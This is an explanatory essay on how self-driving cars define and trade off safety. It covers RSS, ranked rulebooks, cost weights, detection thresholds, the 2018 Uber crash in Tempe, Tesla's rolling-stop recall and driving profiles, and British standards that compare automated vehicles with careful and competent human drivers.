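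RSS is meant as a minimum. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed its limits for extreme cases and expected a separate driving policy to keep the car well clear of them. A company could make its cars slow down more than RSS requires, but a car that only meets the minimum still counts as safe under RSS.

Researchers now use RSS to judge driving as well as to control it. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) applies it to driving functions that run on computers outside the car. A network delay would count towards the response time, and an extra tenth of a second would add about 3 metres to the 40.4-metre gap. In *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), researchers generate simulated crashes and replay each one with a reference driver in place of the system under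 test. If the reference driver avoids the crash, they attribute the crash to the system. They use RSS only as a supporting check. Their main reference is a driver model linked to UN rules, partly because it brakes gradually, as people do, and doesn't switch abruptly between "safe" and "unsafe".

### Ranking rules that conflict

RSS gives little guidance on what a car should do when it can't keep every rule at once. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019), Censi, Slutsky and colleagues propose that developers rank the rules. They worked at nuTonomy, a self-driving car company, and said its cars used this method.

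A rule in their system is a score for how badly a possible outcome violates some requirement, with zero meaning full compliance. A speed-limit rule might count the seconds a car spends above the limit. A rule against hurting people might measure the energy a collision transfers to human bodies, so that if the car can't avoid hitting someone, it at least hits them more slowly.

A rulebook is a set of such rules with an order of priority. One outcome is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on a higher-ranked rule. When every rule has its own rank, the software compares outcomes on the top rule first and moves down the list only to break ties.

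Imagine a car behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line and nothing coming the other way. The developers want the car to leave 1.5 metres of room when it passes, but the lane is wide enough for only 0.6. In this invented example, the car has three options, which violate the rules as follows:

| Option | Missing room for the cyclist | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
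| Pass within the lane | 0.9 m | 0 m | 0 s |
| Cross the line to pass | 0 m | 0.9 m | 1 s |
| Wait behind | 0 m | 0 m | 40 s |

If the developers rank giving the cyclist room first, avoiding delay second and staying inside the line third, the car crosses the line to pass. If they swap the last two, it waits behind the cyclist. If they rank staying inside the line first, avoiding delay second and giving the cyclist room last, it squeezes past without crossing the line. The car's sensors and predictions are the same in each case, so the ranking alone determines how close the car comes to hitting the cyclist.

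Censi and colleagues ran a similar test in which a car had to get past a stationary vehicle. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary. When they reversed the order, the path stayed in the lane and passed closer to the vehicle. In both versions, the rule against getting blocked ranked above the other two. That priority makes sense behind a parked car, which may not move for hours, but behind a cyclist it could make the car squeeze past when it only had to wait.

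In another test, they made two vehicles suddenly appear to the planner 12 metres ahead, both moving towards the car. One was driving the wrong way in the car's lane, and the other was correctly in the opposite lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked as worse, it stayed in its lane and hit the wrong-way vehicle, which avoided blame but made the impact faster. Reordering two rules therefore moved the car from something like the outcome reading of "safe" to the fault reading.

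Censi and colleagues say that a rulebook "fully captures" the concept of RSS if it ranks avoiding at-fault collisions above avoiding other collisions. This seems too strong, since much of RSS consists of the distances and responses that determine who is at fault, and a rulebook with that ranking still needs a test for fault.

If a strict ranking puts the cyclist's room above delay, a single missing centimetre outweighs any delay, however long. Developers can soften this by giving two rules equal rank and adding their scores together, but they then have to choose cost weights, which set how much each score counts. They can also leave some rules unranked, perhaps reflecting a real disagreement of the kind Dobbe and colleagues described, but they still have to settle the order before the planner can choose a path.

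Censi and colleagues reported that nuTonomy's production code had about 15 rules, and they estimated that covering all the road rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. They put human safety at the top but considered the order of the other rule groups open for discussion. They thought that national and global regulations, not engineers alone, should set the priorities for safety and liability after public debate.

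### Traffic law in a form that software can check

Traffic law is an obvious source of rules that the public has already debated, but legislators wrote it for people. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) surveys attempts to translate it into formal logic. Many use temporal logic, which adds ideas such as "always", "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic. A programmer can use it to write that whenever the light is red, the car must eventually stop before the junction. Researchers have translated parts of German traffic law and the Vienna Convention, an international treaty on road traffic, in this way. Others have proposed a machine-readable version of the Highway Code.

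Some of these logics also measure how well a car complies. If a rule requires a gap of at least 22 metres throughout a journey and the gap once shrinks to 21, the logic records a violation of one metre. A planner can use this measure to find the path that breaks the rules least. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) combines this approach with ranked rules, like those in a rulebook. *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026) is about translating traffic rules from ordinary language into Prolog, a programming language based on logic.

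Better translation should reduce mistakes and may reveal contradictions in the law, but it can't supply a number that the law doesn't contain. For example, the Uniform Vehicle Code, on which American states base their traffic laws, prohibits drivers from following more closely than is "reasonable and prudent".

### Priorities from the duty of care

Chris Gerdes, an engineer at Stanford University, and colleagues at Ford think that the wider legal system fills many of these gaps. It includes court decisions and instructions to juries as well as the traffic code. D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues (2022), in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles*, set out the group's proposal for situations in which a car can't satisfy everyone at once. They regard this body of law as a social contract for driving and derive an order of priority from it:

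1. The car must keep its duty of care to every road user, and may not breach its duty to one person to resolve a conflict with another.
2. It may break a traffic rule to avoid or lessen an imminent collision, if no lawful option would work, obeying would do more harm and nobody else's protection suffers.
3. Otherwise it must obey every explicit traffic rule.
4. Where a rule calls for judgement, the car may choose the option that keeps traffic moving, as long as the risk is not unreasonable.

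The permission to break a rule comes from the legal defence of necessity. In Florida, for example, a defendant must show that the danger was real and imminent, that there was no reasonable alternative, and that the harm avoided outweighed the harm done. In *Leming v. Texas*, a Texas appeals court said that a driver commits no offence by prudently leaving a lane to avoid a cyclist who has strayed from the bike lane. Similarly, Gerdes says in Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023) that a driverless car may cross a double yellow line to avoid hitting a bicycle if nothing is coming the other way.

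These principles don't let the car cross the line just to save time. If the car can safely wait behind the slow cyclist, no collision is imminent, so it must wait unless the local traffic code lets drivers cross to pass her. A rulebook that ranked avoiding delay above obeying the line would have made the car cross. Following the law strictly may frustrate passengers, particularly where most human drivers break the rule, and Gerdes notes that some people in the industry want automated cars to speed when humans do. D'Amato and colleagues answer that cars that follow the law give lawmakers more control. If a town lowered the speed limit on the street with the vans, every such car would slow down, while nobody expects every human driver to do so.

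The principles are most controversial when a collision is unavoidable. Suppose the cyclist swerves in front of the car while another car is approaching in the opposite lane. The driverless car must brake as hard as it can, but it may not swerve into the oncoming car, even if that would probably injure fewer people. Gerdes argues that the car should resolve the conflict with the person who created it, and that people who follow the rules should be able to trust that it won't hit them to save someone else. He also doubts that software could predict injuries quickly and accurately enough to justify any other choice.

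The doubt about prediction is reasonable in most crashes, but it is weaker when the choice is between scraping an oncoming car at low speed and running over a child, because almost anyone could say which is worse. When a six-year-old created the conflict, it is also uncomfortable to appeal to who created it. If safety is judged by outcomes, the car's restraint in such a case would be unsafe. D'Amato and colleagues accept this drawback because they think each person's right to care comes before reducing total harm.

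They claim that developers can translate the principles into engineering requirements with "no need for new laws or endless philosophical debate". Ford was using the work to develop requirements in early 2023, according to Gerdes. The translation still involves choices. State laws differ, and few traffic cases reach an appeals court, so many rules have no ruling to clarify them. Under the group's method, developers must also set a duty-of-care envelope around the car, which is the smallest acceptable distance to another road user. This distance varies with speed, weather and whether the other road user is a pedestrian or a vehicle, and a court may never have considered the distance a developer picks.

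In his conference talk *How Duty of Care Defines Society's Top-Level Safety Requirement for Automated Vehicles*, Gerdes (2023) argued that society has already answered the question "How Safe is Safe Enough?" through the duties it places on human drivers. He said his method leaves developers some freedom to differ. On the street with the vans, two companies could both accept a duty to look out for hidden children and still disagree about how fast a child might run out.

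## How do cost weights, training data and thresholds decide what the car treats as safe?

Written rules usually leave a car several permitted ways to drive down a street, and its planning software has to pick one. A common method is to generate many candidate paths, each with its own speeds, score every path for what is bad about it, and drive the one with the lowest score. Engineers call this score a cost. In a simple planner:

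cost = w_r × risk + w_d × delay + w_c × discomfort

Risk is the expected harm along the path, delay is the time lost compared with the fastest path, and discomfort usually measures how hard and how abruptly the car brakes, accelerates or turns. The designers choose the three cost weights, the w's, which convert risk, delay and discomfort into a single unit.

### The price of two seconds

The figures in this example are invented. A car has to drive 50 metres past a row of parked vans on a street with a 50 km/h limit. Its planner compares a speed of 8 metres per second (29 km/h) with 12 (43 km/h). The faster pass takes 4.17 seconds instead of 6.25, which saves 2.08 seconds. Once in a million passes, a child steps out 12 metres ahead. The car takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

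At 8 metres per second, the car travels 4 metres while reacting and another 4 while braking, so it stops 4 metres short of the child. At 12 metres per second, it travels 6 metres before it starts to brake. It can't stop in the remaining 6 metres, and it hits the child at about 6.9 metres per second (25 km/h).

Over a million passes, the faster speed saves 2.08 million seconds, or about 24 days, and injures one child. If we ignore discomfort, the planner slows down only if its designers weighted that collision more heavily than 24 days of delay.

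Most people would probably want the car to slow down. If an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20, 24 days come to about $11,600, which is very little compared with a serious injury to a child. But whether the car slows also depends on what else the designers count. If they include the delay to three cars behind, the collision has to be worse than 96 days of delay before the car slows. If they instead treat the discomfort of slowing down and speeding up again as equal to one second of delay, the threshold rises from 24 days to 36.

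The estimated probability of a collision matters as much as the weight given to it. If the software estimates that a child steps out once in a hundred million passes, the collision has to be weighted as worse than six years of delay for avoiding it to justify slowing each pass. An estimate a hundred times too low therefore has the same effect as a weight a hundred times too small, and anyone who inspected only the weights would miss the error.

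A real planner would also consider speeds in between. At 10.4 metres per second, the car can just stop within 12 metres, and the delay over a million passes falls to about 7 days. This speed looks so good only because the example always puts the child exactly 12 metres ahead. If she stepped out 10 metres ahead, the car would hit her at about 20 km/h, while a car driving at 8 metres per second would still stop in time.

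Anyone who has the weights can work out how many days of delay a collision is worth, even though the designers may never have written it down. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) makes a similar calculation for reward functions, the scores researchers use to train driving software. It compares the scores for a successful trip, a crash halfway through the trip, and not moving at all, then finds the mix of successes and crashes that scores the same as not moving. For one published reward function, that mix was one successful trip for every three crashes. If a trip is 1 km long, that is one collision every 0.83 km. Software trained on this score might still learn to avoid crashes, but driving would score higher than staying put even if the car crashed about once a kilometre.

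The same reasoning applies when the car passes the vans. If the weights make the collision as bad as ten days of delay, the planner chooses the faster speed whenever it estimates the chance of the collision at less than about one in 415,000 passes, or one injured child per 20,700 km of such streets. A regulator or a parent could challenge that figure much more easily than a weight in the code.

### A planner that counts other people's risk

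The simple cost function has one term for risk and doesn't specify whose risk it is. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) describes a planner that calculates a separate risk for each road user and then tries to distribute the risks fairly.

For every candidate path, their software estimates the probability that the car will collide with each person or vehicle nearby, using a neural network that predicts where they will go. It multiplies this probability by the harm the collision would do, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers estimated harm from the masses and speeds involved, the angle and the point of impact, using a formula fitted to American crash records, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. They deliberately left out age and gender.

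The planner first checks each path against a maximum acceptable risk. It may choose a path above this limit only if no other is available. For example, if overtaking a cyclist is too risky, the car stays behind. If every path is too risky, the planner ignores delay and comfort and considers only the risk cost. That cost combines four principles:

- **Overall risk:** the average risk to everyone the car has detected.
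- **Equality:** the average difference in risk between one road user and another.
- **Priority for the worst-off:** the greatest harm that anyone might suffer, however unlikely it is.
- **Responsibility:** a discount on the risk to people who created the danger.

The planner combines the rival readings of "safe" in a single calculation. The maximum acceptable risk corresponds to the threshold reading, overall risk to the outcome reading, equality and priority for the worst-off to the distribution reading, and responsibility to the fault reading. The planner's designers still have to decide how much weight to give each one.

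An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose a car can take one of three paths, which create the following risks in some suitable unit. The last column is the sum of the average and the difference, weighted equally, and leaves out the other principles.

| Path | Risk to child | Risk to passenger | Average | Difference | Risk cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 1 | 2.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
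| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

A planner that minimized only overall risk would choose A. Adding a weight on equality of risk makes B the best path, which protects the child and increases the passenger's risk. But C now also beats A because its risks are more equal, even though they are higher for both the child and the passenger. The planner would therefore choose C if B were unavailable. A smaller weight on equality would prevent this, but it would give the child less protection in other cases.

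The responsibility principle is harder to apply. The software calculates where each road user could legally and physically go. It treats a collision outside that area as a sign that the person broke a rule, and gives the risk to that person less weight, though never zero. It always gives slightly less weight to the risk to drivers of motor vehicles, because their vehicles bring more danger to the road. Geisslinger and colleagues hope the principle will discourage people from relying on automated cars to stop when they step in front of them. They concede that software may be unable to tell a careless pedestrian from one fleeing danger.

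Geisslinger and colleagues tested the ethical planner in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios, some taken from recordings of real traffic and others designed to be dangerous. They compared it with a "selfish" planner, which minimised only the risk to its own car, and a "standard" one, which ignored risk. The ethical and selfish planners both reduced risk for everyone. Among the 100 highest risks for each group, the ethical planner put pedestrians and cyclists at much lower risk than the selfish one did, and it added little to the risk for its own car. Pedestrians and cyclists still faced more risk than the car did, because a collision hurts them more.

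In the simulated crashes, total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners, which the researchers attribute to imperfect risk estimates and the small number of crashes. The simulated road users didn't react to the car, so the researchers left the responsibility principle out of the test. The experiment therefore gives reasonable evidence that changing the cost function can move risk from pedestrians to passengers, at least as the planner estimates risk. The researchers gave all the principles equal weight as an example and left the real weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a future social consensus.

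### When to believe a sensor

A planner can only protect people the car has detected. Detection software typically scores how likely each possible object is to be, say, a pedestrian, and developers set a threshold score above which the car acts on the detection. If the threshold is too low, the car brakes for shadows and plastic bags, and if it is too high, the car misses people.

In principle, the costs of the two mistakes determine the threshold. Suppose p is the probability that a pedestrian is really there, M is the cost of failing to brake for her and F is the cost of braking for nothing. The car should brake when:

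p × M > (1 − p) × F

If missing a pedestrian is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the car should brake whenever the probability that a pedestrian is there is above about 0.1 per cent. If it is only 100 times as bad, the threshold rises to about 1 per cent.

Such low thresholds can make a car brake too often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car encounters 10,000 harmless shapes for every child in its path and mistakes 1 per cent of them for children. It would then brake unnecessarily 100 times for each time it braked for a child. Passengers would hate this, and a driver following too closely might hit the car from behind.

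Better sensors would reduce both kinds of mistake. Developers can also let the car check again before it brakes, but *Fast or Accurate?* (Cooper and Levy, 2022) explains why this involves a trade-off. A car's sensors work separately and may disagree, for example when one camera can see a pedestrian and another can't yet. Resolving the disagreement makes the car's picture of the street more accurate, but it takes time. Waiting for a better picture may be safer on an empty country road with a possible pedestrian far ahead, but an extra half-second could be catastrophic on a busy city street.

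If each car in the earlier example with the vans took an extra half-second to confirm that the child was real, the slower one would use up its entire 4-metre margin and stop just as it reached her. The faster one would hit her at its full 12 metres per second, before it had begun to brake. A company could therefore choose a cautious speed and lose the benefit through a setting elsewhere in the software.

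Cooper and Levy argue that this setting is a choice about values as well as a technical detail, and that regulators should have the tools to examine it. They also want cars to keep records that would let investigators tell a crash caused by a deliberate trade-off from one caused by a bug or a broken sensor.

### One second in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An experimental ADS, rather than a driver-assistance system, was driving the car. Uber employed an operator in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

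The most detailed account is the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents. It reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's own data:

| Seconds before impact | Speed | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Detected the woman by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
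| 5.2 to 2.5 | 45 mph | Changed the classification repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 44 mph | Classified her as "other", partly in its lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | Classified her as a bicycle in its path and recognised an emergency |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | Returned control to the operator, who had taken the wheel |

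The sensors detected the woman early enough, but the software failed to predict where she was going. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier movements and either treated her as stationary or predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The software also assigned no goal to pedestrians who were not near a crossing, and the NTSB found that the design did not allow for jaywalkers. The engineers had in effect designed the car's predictions around pedestrians who cross lawfully.

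Several thresholds determined what happened next. Uber's system defined an emergency as needing to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, or increase braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, to avoid a collision. In an emergency, the system held back its braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. It did not warn the operator when this delay began. Uber told investigators that it added the delay because it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

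If the system could still avoid the collision after that second, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed. If it couldn't, it would sound an alarm and slow down gently. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe.

Rough arithmetic from the recorded speeds suggests that braking at 7 metres per second squared from the start of the emergency would have reduced the impact speed from 39 mph to under 20 mph. But Uber limited how quickly braking could increase, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach that level and would still have hit the woman at more than 30 mph. Removing the one-second delay would therefore have achieved little unless Uber had also let the car brake more abruptly.

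The Volvo that Uber had modified came with automatic emergency braking, which Uber's self-driving system switched off whenever it was driving. Volvo simulated how the braking would have responded to 20 variations of the woman's movements. It avoided the collision in 17 of them, because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear, and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so it probably overstates how well the braking would have worked. Volvo and Uber both said the two systems were incompatible, partly because their radars used the same frequencies.

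The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. An attentive operator, it concluded, would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision, Arizona's weak oversight, and the pedestrian's decision to cross where she did while impaired by drugs.

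The operator's role makes the thresholds more important, though, because the one-second delay was reasonable only if a human was ready to brake during it. Uber had accepted more missed hazards in exchange for fewer false alarms, and it relied on the operator to respond to the hazards the system missed. But the operator had been looking down for a third of the time the car was moving, and Uber had no effective way of preventing this.

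After the crash, Uber changed the software to remember an object's movements when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't avoid a collision. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact, according to Fortune (2019).

A later investigation also raised questions about missed hazards. In October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, began investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) responds properly in poor visibility. Despite its name, FSD is a driver-assistance system. NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis after identifying nine incidents, one of them fatal.

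### Learning from human drivers

Uber's engineers wrote their limits into the software, but a developer can also train a neural network to drive using recordings of people driving. In an end-to-end system, a single network turns camera images or other sensor data into either a path or steering and braking commands. During training, the software repeatedly adjusts the network to bring its output closer to what the human driver did.

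Nobody has to choose a weight for delay in such a system, because the human drivers have already traded time against risk. If they usually passed the vans at 12 metres per second, the network will learn to do the same. It will behave as if someone had decided that hitting the child was less bad than 24 days of delay, although the drivers probably never thought about it and most of them never saw a child step out. If a child steps out once in a million passes, 100,000 recorded passes have about a 90 per cent chance of including no example, and the network would then learn from people driving fast with nothing going wrong.

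Networks can learn illegal habits in the same way. Suppose a developer has 1,000 recordings of drivers at a stop sign. In 700 the driver rolls through at 2 metres per second, and in the other 300 the driver stops. A network trained to minimise average squared error would cross the line at 1.4 metres per second, which none of the drivers did. A network trained to reproduce the full range of behaviour would roll through about 70 per cent of the time. Neither network would reliably make the full stop the law requires unless the developers found some way to teach it.

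Deleting the 700 illegal examples would probably help, but the remaining drivers may have had a particular reason to stop. If most of them stopped because another car was coming, the network might learn to stop for cars and not for signs. Choosing only "good" drivers raises a similar problem, because someone has to decide what good driving is. Drivers who rarely brake hard might be careful, or they might mostly drive on empty roads.

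Developers can also train the network in a simulator, rewarding it for driving well. Suppose a full stop at a stop sign takes three seconds longer than rolling through. The network will score better by breaking the law if the penalty for rolling through equals two seconds of delay, and by stopping if it equals four. The developers began with human driving so that they wouldn't have to specify every trade-off, but correcting the result requires them to choose a weight again. They could also check the network's output against a written rule before it reaches the brakes, such as the minimum distance defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, but they would have to choose the rule's parameters too.

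### Tesla's rolling stops

Engineers can also give a car a human habit deliberately. In October 2020, Tesla released an update to a test version of FSD that allowed cars to roll through some stop signs. The driver had to supervise the car throughout, so this was driver assistance. NHTSA (2022) classed the later recall as driver assistance too, though its label also included the words "autonomous/self driving".

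Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have enabled the feature. The car had to be travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h) towards a junction where every road in had a stop sign and a speed limit of 30 mph or less. The software had to have detected no relevant moving cars near the junction, and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility also had to be sufficient. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

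Many people already drive much as these conditions describe, though perhaps a little less cautiously. But rolling through a stop sign is illegal in most American states, as Green Car Reports pointed out. Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 about the feature, and the day after the second meeting it decided to recall 53,822 cars. The recall was a software update that switched the feature off.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues", according to Insurance Journal (2022). His claim has some support. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the feature, according to the recall report, and a car moving at 5.6 mph that reacts in half a second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared needs only about 1.6 metres to stop. Someone who judges safety by outcomes might reasonably have wanted evidence of harm before a recall.

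The absence of reported crashes is weak evidence, though, without a count of how many rolling stops the cars made. The conditions for a rolling stop also depended on the software detecting every relevant road user. If it missed a pedestrian, a full stop would give the sensors more time to detect her and give her more time to notice the car. Other drivers also expect cars to stop at a stop sign. Tesla told NHTSA in its report that entering the junction without stopping "may increase the risk of collision".

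The dispute over how closely FSD should follow traffic law continued after the recall. According to Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023), NHTSA asked Tesla a year later to file another recall over the software's behaviour in four kinds of road situation. In October 2025, the agency opened an investigation covering 2.88 million cars, after reports that FSD had run red lights and driven into opposing lanes. Carrier Management (2025) counted 58 reports, including 14 crashes.

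### Choosing a driving style

Waymo has also made its cars, which have no human driver to supervise them, drive more like people. In June 2025, its director of product management, David Margines, argued that an assertive car is safer because it does what other drivers expect. SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, reported his claim that Waymo's data supported this, but said it had not seen the data.

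Six months later, another Waymo manager, Chris Ludwick, told The Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive" and needed to do so to expand in San Francisco's busy traffic. The article, *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), also includes an interview with a pedestrian who was surprised when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed in front of it. According to electrive's *Waymo’s driving style takes a turn towards more aggressive* (2025), the newspaper's other examples included illegal U-turns and the "California stop", in which a car slows at a stop sign without quite stopping. Tesla had removed a similar rolling stop from its driver assistance in 2022.

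Waymo's argument is plausible, because an overcautious car can lead other drivers to take risks. But we can't tell from newspaper examples how often the cars break traffic rules, and predictability can't justify every change. A pedestrian who has just cleared the bumper may be more reassured by a car that waits than by one that has learned to accelerate as soon as it can.

Tesla lets the driver choose the car's driving style. After FSD version 14 was released in 2025, drivers could no longer set a maximum speed and instead chose from five "speed profiles", ranging from "Sloth" to "Mad Max". IT之家's *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能，引发车主不满* (2026), a Chinese report on owners' complaints, says that each profile determines how fast the car goes and how often it overtakes and changes lanes. Tesla describes Mad Max as having "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes" than the Hurry profile, according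 to Engadget's *Federal investigators are looking into Tesla's Mad Max mode*.

The same Tesla driving profile can behave differently after a software update. Some owners complained that the Standard profile was too fast, while others found that even Mad Max sometimes drove below the speed limit. Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, still rejected calls to bring back the maximum speed setting, which he considers bad design. IT之家 reports that the company now aims to train the software to match the preferences of the car's occupants.

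FSD is still driver assistance. Reuters' *US agency asks Tesla about 'Mad Max' driver assistance mode* (2025) reported that NHTSA, when it asked Tesla about Mad Max, stressed that the human behind the wheel is "fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws. Making the driver responsible for speeding doesn't answer Gilbert's objection to cars that learn only their owners' preferences, since the chosen profile also affects everyone else on the street. Geisslinger and colleagues call user choice an important requirement but also want all road users to agree on the weights, and they don't resolve this conflict.

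In June 2026, the Swedish Transport Administration objected to a related FSD feature called Speed Offset, which lets a car exceed the posted limit by a margin the driver sets. In a letter to the EU committee considering FSD's approval, it warned that systematic speeding by automated systems could undermine the law and the expected safety benefits of automation. It recommended a vote against approval unless Tesla removed the feature (Claims Journal, 2026). *Tesla faces Full Self-Driving pushback in EU over ‘speeding’*, from Teslarati, a website that covers Tesla closely, replied that Americans speed almost every day and often treat the limit as a minimum, but acknowledged that people in other countries drive less aggressively.

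Eight EU countries had approved FSD by early October, but the EU had postponed its own vote until December at the earliest, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD changed its mind mid-intersection* (2026).

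## Which human driver should the machine be compared with?

"As safe as a human" means little unless it specifies which human, because people drive differently. Some Americans treat the speed limit as a minimum while others keep to it, and the dispute over Tesla's Speed Offset was partly about which of them a car should resemble. A self-driving car could be compared with at least five kinds of driver: the average driver, the average unimpaired driver, the careful and competent driver, the driver who causes no at-fault crash, and an ideal driver.

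### Five drivers in one town

Suppose the people of a town drive 100 million miles a year and have 200 crashes. These figures are invented:

| Who was driving | Miles (millions) | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impaired or distracted drivers | 20 | 80 | 4.0 |
| Alert drivers who aren't always careful | 50 | 96 | 1.9 |
| Careful and competent drivers | 30 | 24 | 0.8 |
| Everyone | 100 | 200 | 2.0 |

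An ADS has 1.2 crashes per million miles, 40 per cent fewer than the average driver's 2.0 on the same streets. If it took over all the driving, the town would have 80 fewer crashes a year. The average represents the driving that the ADS would replace, and police and insurers already count the crashes. But drunk and distracted drivers raise the average, which makes it easier to beat. Four-fifths of the town's miles are driven more safely than average, and a careful driver who switched to the ADS would raise her crash rate by half, from 0.8 to 1.2.

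Leaving out the impaired and distracted drivers gives 120 crashes in 80 million miles, or 1.5 per million. That seems a fair comparison, since nobody would license a machine that drove like a drunk person. Britain's draft safety principles, in the consultation *Automated vehicles*, say that any human data used for comparison should represent drivers "who are unimpaired, not distracted and follow traffic rules". The last condition would also exclude the many sober people who speed. Researchers have to estimate the crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because police can test a driver for alcohol after a crash but nobody records how many miles such drivers cover without crashing.

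The ADS fails against the careful and competent driver because it has 50 per cent more crashes. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) calls this standard the legal benchmark for whether a human is driving safely. It isn't really a crash rate, and a court can apply it to a single manoeuvre without waiting for millions of miles of data. Its weakness is vagueness. The government asked for evidence on its safety principles in 2025, and its summary of the replies, also called *Automated vehicles*, mentions a few respondents who thought the standard hard to define. Some of them pointed out that case law sets no absolute standard for careless or dangerous driving, and so none for careful driving.

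A driver who causes no crashes is a harder benchmark for a fleet to meet than for one person, because a fleet drives far more miles. Suppose the town's careful drivers were at fault in 9 of their 24 crashes over 30 million miles. Without those nine, their rate would fall to 0.5 crashes per million miles. At nine at-fault crashes per 30 million miles, someone who drives 7,500 miles a year would cause one about every 440 years, so most careful people would be right to say they already meet the standard. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a year with the same skill would fail the standard because it would cause 15 crashes a year. The benchmark does focus on the harm a car is responsible for but, like the fault reading, it lets a car pass even if it fails to avoid crashes caused by other people's mistakes.

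An ideal driver would foresee some of those mistakes. If she avoided 6 of the remaining 15 crashes, her rate would be 0.3. Machines don't get tired or drunk, so there is a case for holding them to a higher standard than any human. But nobody can observe an ideal driver, so someone has to model her and decide how much she foresees, and they could always choose a little more.

The labels for these drivers are also used loosely. The British consultation mentions a company that compares its system with an "ideal human driver" who never gets distracted or fatigued, and suggests this driver may resemble the careful and competent one "under some definitions". In the invented town, a driver who is merely never distracted or tired seems likely to have a crash rate closer to 1.5 per million miles than to 0.3.

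### How Britain chose

Britain has argued about these candidates in public for several years. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, which recommend legal reforms, reviewed the law on automated vehicles over four years. They consulted on three possible standards. A self-driving vehicle would have to:

1. match a careful and competent human driver;
2. match a human driver who is never to blame for a crash; or
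3. do better, taken as a whole, than the average human driver.

All the respondents agreed that automated vehicles should generally be safer than human drivers, but they disagreed about everything else. In their joint report of January 2022, the commissions recommended that the law require the transport secretary to publish a safety standard. This would leave the choice to a politician, which is defensible if Dobbe and colleagues are right that such choices are political.

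The government of the day then proposed the first option in a policy paper. Self-driving vehicles would have to meet the standard expected of human drivers, which is to be "competent and careful". Of those who responded, 56 per cent were in favour and 39 per cent against. Several critics wanted a more ambitious standard, while others worried that the vehicles couldn't meet this one, or that meeting it wouldn't reduce collisions. Many respondents wanted to know what "competent and careful" meant.

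The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 aims for self-driving vehicles to match careful and competent drivers and to make Britain's roads safer overall. Meeting one aim does not guarantee meeting the other. The ADS with 1.2 crashes per million miles could make the town's roads safer by replacing average driving, but it would fall short of the careful driver. A better ADS, with 0.8 crashes per million miles, would match the careful driver. But if it was so cheap and convenient that the town's traffic tripled to 300 million miles a year, the town would have 240 crashes a year instead of 200.

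The Act allows the minister to require a level of safety "equivalent to, or higher than" that of careful and competent drivers. The June 2026 draft sets an equivalent level as the minimum that vehicles are expected to meet.

### Why not ask for more?

The Department for Transport's first reason is that nobody has defined a higher standard. Industry respondents in particular said that no measurable version existed. When the department asked what driving above the careful and competent level would look like, many answers repeated things that people had listed under careful and competent driving. This is a fair point, but it applies almost as well to the standard the department chose. The department concedes in its consultation that "No clear definition of careful and competent driving emerged" from the same exercise.

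The department's second reason is that the UN's regulation uses the careful and competent driver as its standard, so a stricter British rule would add requirements that manufacturers don't face elsewhere. The department thinks this would slow authorisation and delay the safety benefits. Respondents who shared that worry expected higher costs for developers, fewer companies entering the market and less investment in Britain.

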